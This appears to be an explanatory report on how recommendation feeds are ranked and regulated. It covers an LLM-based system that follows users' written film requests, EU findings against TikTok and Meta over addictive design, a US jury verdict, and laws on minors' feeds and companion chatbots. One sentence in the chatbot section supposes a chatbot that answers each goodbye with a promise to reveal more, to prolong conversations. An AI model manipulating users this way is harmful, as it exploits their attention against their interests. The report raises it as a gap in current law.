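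A language model could estimate v by reading the request and judging each item, but a large platform may have billions of items. The researchers instead had one language model write requests that users might make and another judge how well films matched them, which gave 220,000 examples. They used these examples to train smaller models that turn each request and each film into a list of numbers, so that multiplying the two lists approximates the judgement. The system can compute the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model. The system can also search the whole catalogue for each request. Most earlier systems could only reorder a short list of posts, which doesn't help if the list has nothing the user asked for.

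The researchers tried the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for good recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, participants rated their ability to express what they wanted at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. They had already seen 5% of the recommended films with requests, compared with 15% without.

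Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The short test also recorded only whether people pressed "Interested", and a documentary that looks interesting on a list may stay unwatched for a year. The researchers set w at 0.995 when blending two rankings, which presumably left the engagement ranking very little influence. The study is therefore better evidence about following requests than about balancing them against past behaviour.

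Film enthusiasts who have rated at least ten films may also be unusually good at describing what they like. The lottery players in Ellis and Huang's experiment wrote instructions that were less useful to an AI than their past choices. But those participants had to write everything at once and couldn't see the results. On Letterboxd, people could read the recommendations and rewrite the request, and one participant made hers vaguer because she wanted some surprises.

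Other researchers are working on social media, where users' requests might do more to reduce hostility. Carroll and colleagues describe work from 2025 that uses language models to build custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. They also cite *Alexandria* (2026), which lets people choose values such as "knowledge" or "tradition" and has a language model reorder their feeds to match. Letting users pick their own values partly addresses the worry that a company will impose its idea of a good life. But users who ask for posts that agree with them will presumably get them, and the feed that Milli's team simulated from stated preferences showed people much less of the other political side.

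A bigger obstacle is that few people may use these controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than the follow button. Only 0.72% of people turned on a Meta setting that hides like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. One platform increased the use of a control tenfold by making it more prominent, but typing a sentence takes more effort than pressing a button.

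Even when a user writes a request, the company decides how much weight, w, it gets in the ranking. Platforms usually set such weights with A/B tests. If they judge those tests by time spent, they will lower w whenever following people's requests shortens their visits. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users set w themselves. Otherwise, when a user asks for fewer political quarrels, the platform may reduce them only as far as its engagement targets allow.

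## Laws and lawsuits on designs that maximise use

A platform that lets users write requests still decides how much those requests count, but lawmakers and courts have begun to limit companies' control over some of these decisions. Some rules target a feature, such as autoplay, or the default feed. Others target an age group or the goal of the ranking. Legislators in 35 US states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court.

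### Autoplay and endless feeds

The EU's main law on platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use, except those run by the smallest companies, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to users' physical and mental well-being. The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for Meta, which took in about $201 billion in 2025, would be about $12 billion.

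In 2026, the Commission accused two companies of breaching the DSA through the design of their apps.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objects to | Changes it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same four features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less focused on engagement |
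| 6 November | TikTok | A "For You" feed that keeps showing similar videos, even about sadness or body image | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, test the algorithm regularly |

All three findings were still preliminary in early November 2026, and the companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) faults TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, both of which TikTok logs. An A/B test that rewards time spent would count a minor's extra hour at 2 a.m. as a success, even though the Commission treats such use as a warning sign. The Commission also criticises TikTok's screen-time tools as easy to dismiss, whereas the app limits that Allcott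 and colleagues tested were harder to bypass.

In the model of a user who stays longer than she wants, switching off autoplay makes a feed less moreish. But the company can still fill the feed with whatever it predicts people will watch longest, so a rule about features still lets it use watch time as the proxy. This may be why the Commission also asks for changes to the recommender.

TikTok calls the February findings "categorically false". In Lexology's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, the lawyer Edward Taelman says the Commission is in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. That description is fair, but the objection is much stronger if people find the app attractive because they value it than if they have trouble leaving it. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable".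 The Commission's task is somewhat easier than proving that autoplay made particular people ill, because under the DSA it must show that a company failed to properly assess and reduce a risk.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A jury in Los Angeles had to decide whether design had harmed a particular person. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had led to addictive use and contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She sued in 2023, accusing the companies of negligence and of failing to warn users. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial.

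Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused their case on the apps' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that the companies knew their products harmed children and put profits first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified.

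On 25 March 2026, the jurors found both companies negligent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They also found that the companies knew their platforms could have adverse effects on minors and had not adequately warned users. They had deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. They awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

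Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This doesn't directly rebut the verdict, because the jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have several. But it is a reasonable warning against generalising from the case. The jury considered the harm to one woman, which is little evidence of how often the same features harm other teenagers. The experiments that paid people, mostly adults, to leave Facebook found small average effects. The verdict and the experiments could both be right if a design hardly affects most users but seriously harms a few.

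The appeals courts may also have to consider how far design can be separated from content. People would not keep scrolling through an endless feed of dull posts, so a lawyer who blames infinite scroll is arguably also blaming the posts. The defendants objected many times during the trial that the plaintiff's case was straying into content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

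Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The threat to the company comes from thousands of similar lawsuits. The day before that award, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought over child exploitation on its platforms. Damages don't prohibit any particular way of ranking content, though. A company that expects to pay them might add warnings, drop autoplay for teenagers or stop maximising time spent, whichever costs least.

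### Feeds that ignore the user's profile

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Users generally have to find this option and switch it on. The feed may still depend on engagement. For example, a platform can show the most-watched videos in the user's country without profiling the user, but that list is still ranked by how much other people watched.

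Two American states went further for minors in 2024. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 bar platforms from giving an "addictive feed" to users under 18 without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed roughly as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The laws therefore restrict personalisation more than they restrict engagement. A feed that used a girl's survey answers to learn which posts she was glad to have seen could count as addictive, while a list of the posts with the most replies nationwide might not.

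New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of California's law standing but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

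The free-speech objection is that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, as it is for a newspaper editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but it left open whether it covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". A company that says its feed gives people what their behaviour reveals they want may therefore weaken its claim that the feed is its own speech. Readers also have an interest in receiving information, and a law that makes a feed worse at finding what a teenager needs may burden that interest even if the feed is not the company's speech.

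Moehring and colleagues object to chronological mandates for practical reasons. Newest-first feeds reward accounts that post constantly, as spammers do, and a service without a "follow" button has no followed accounts to draw posts from. Experiments on ranking also provide little evidence that chronological feeds make people less polarised. A ban on personalisation applies equally to streams of dieting videos and to useful recommendations, so a teenager with an unusual hobby may lose the only feed that helped them find others who share it.

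### Age limits and companion chatbots

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict children's access to many social networks and video-sharing platforms. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, children under 13 could not have accounts, parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds with at most an hour of use a day, and teenagers could open their own accounts from 15. The proposal is not yet law and may change.

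Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Act's separate rules on safe design would protect minors until they turn 18. The rules would apply unless a company had established that the user was an adult. Adults who want an ordinary feed might therefore have to prove their age, which would reduce their privacy. The company could then optimise their feeds for the same proxies as before.

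Paternalism is a weaker objection to these limits than to limits on adults, but a 14-year-old's wishes still matter. The limits can also be defended without overruling her, because a law that covers a whole age group could help people leave together, as many of the TikTok users whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed wanted to. But those users were college students, and nobody asked 14-year-olds the same questions.

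The KIDS Act would also cover companion chatbots. Companies would have to test for risks before launch and avoid features that can create emotional dependency through simulated relationships. By default, a chatbot could not use a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except to protect the minor's safety.

American rules are narrower. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, passed the same year, requires equally frequent reminders for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law stops a company from training its chatbot to prolong conversations. For example, a chatbot could extend a chat every evening by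 answering each goodbye with a promise to reveal one more thing, while keeping the chat well under three hours.

### Changing the signals a feed may use

European regulators have gone furthest towards regulating the use of engagement as a proxy. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors* describes them as the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit ones, such as survey answers and chosen topics. Under the guidelines, platforms should not use implicit signals to recommend posts to minors unless doing so is in the child's best interests. They are not binding, but they influence how the Commission judges compliance. A European Parliament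 committee later called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to Lewis Silkin's *European parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025).

The November case against TikTok applies the same distinction to a feed that adults also use. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites Commission officials as saying that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", which may be harmless to watch once but damaging to watch hundreds of times. They concluded that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit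 hole’ recommendations* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something.

The Commission's position on TikTok is the most direct legal challenge so far to treating behaviour as a preference. When a woman presses "not interested" on dieting videos and then watches the next one to the end, TikTok has conflicting evidence about what she wants, and the Commission wants it to follow the button press. That seems right for her. It would not help a woman with an eating disorder who asks for more such videos, because a stated preference can also go against a person's interests.

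Removing viewing time would also make a feed less useful to the many people who never press buttons such as "like". Companies predict most survey answers from behaviour, which can include viewing time, so a strict ban on using it could make it harder to rank by what people say they want. A narrower rule would let a company use viewing time to predict whether someone will be glad they watched a video, but not to rank videos higher simply because people watch them.

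The wording of the KIDS Act will matter for the same reason. According to National Law Review, the proposal would switch off engagement-based signals for minors by default, whereas Martin describes a ban on relying *solely* on them. A company might comply with the ban Martin describes by giving survey answers 1% of the weight in its ranking and watch time the other 99%.

### Publishing the goal and testing it for a year

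Moehring and colleagues would let companies keep personalising feeds and using some engagement data, but require them to publish the data and weights that go into their rankings and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a reply counted as much as five likes.

Platforms would also have to publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that build their feeds. A company might measure users' well-being every year but still promote engineers for raising time spent, and the engineers would probably then put time spent ahead of well-being.

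All users would be able to choose a feed designed for long-term value, and minors would get one by default. If a company knew too little about what benefits minors in the long term, it would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead. For countries outside the United States, the report recommends making the long-term feed the default for adults too.

Companies would apparently still choose how to measure long-term value, which is a weakness. A company could pick retention, which can rise as easily from habit as from benefit to users. Publication would at least let researchers and regulators object to that choice.

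Finally, platforms would have to run holdout experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months. They would publish the combined results, which an independent auditor would check. An A/B test usually covers one change for a week or two, so it can miss effects that take time to appear, as happened when Facebook tested dropping its quality measures.

Short tests can also miss many small losses that add up. Suppose a company makes 40 changes in a year, and each lowers users' satisfaction by 0.005 SD. In each A/B test, it surveys 20,000 people with the change and 20,000 without. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is √(1/20,000 + 1/20,000), or 0.01 SD. That is twice the loss, so no single test is likely to detect it. If the losses simply add up, people with all 40 changes end the year 0.2 SD less satisfied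 than the holdout group. A survey of the same size would easily detect that difference, which is 20 times the standard error.

Like the ranking experiments, a holdout group misses how a new feed changes what authors write. The company also has to follow up with people who quit, because a feed that drove away its unhappiest users could look better in a survey of those who remain. If the company records only visits and time spent, it will learn about engagement over the year but not about well-being.

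Keeping people on an old design can also hurt them. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not show whether the changes would have saved him. But a law that requires year-long holdouts should let companies give urgent safety fixes to everyone, even though they would learn less about how well the fixes work.
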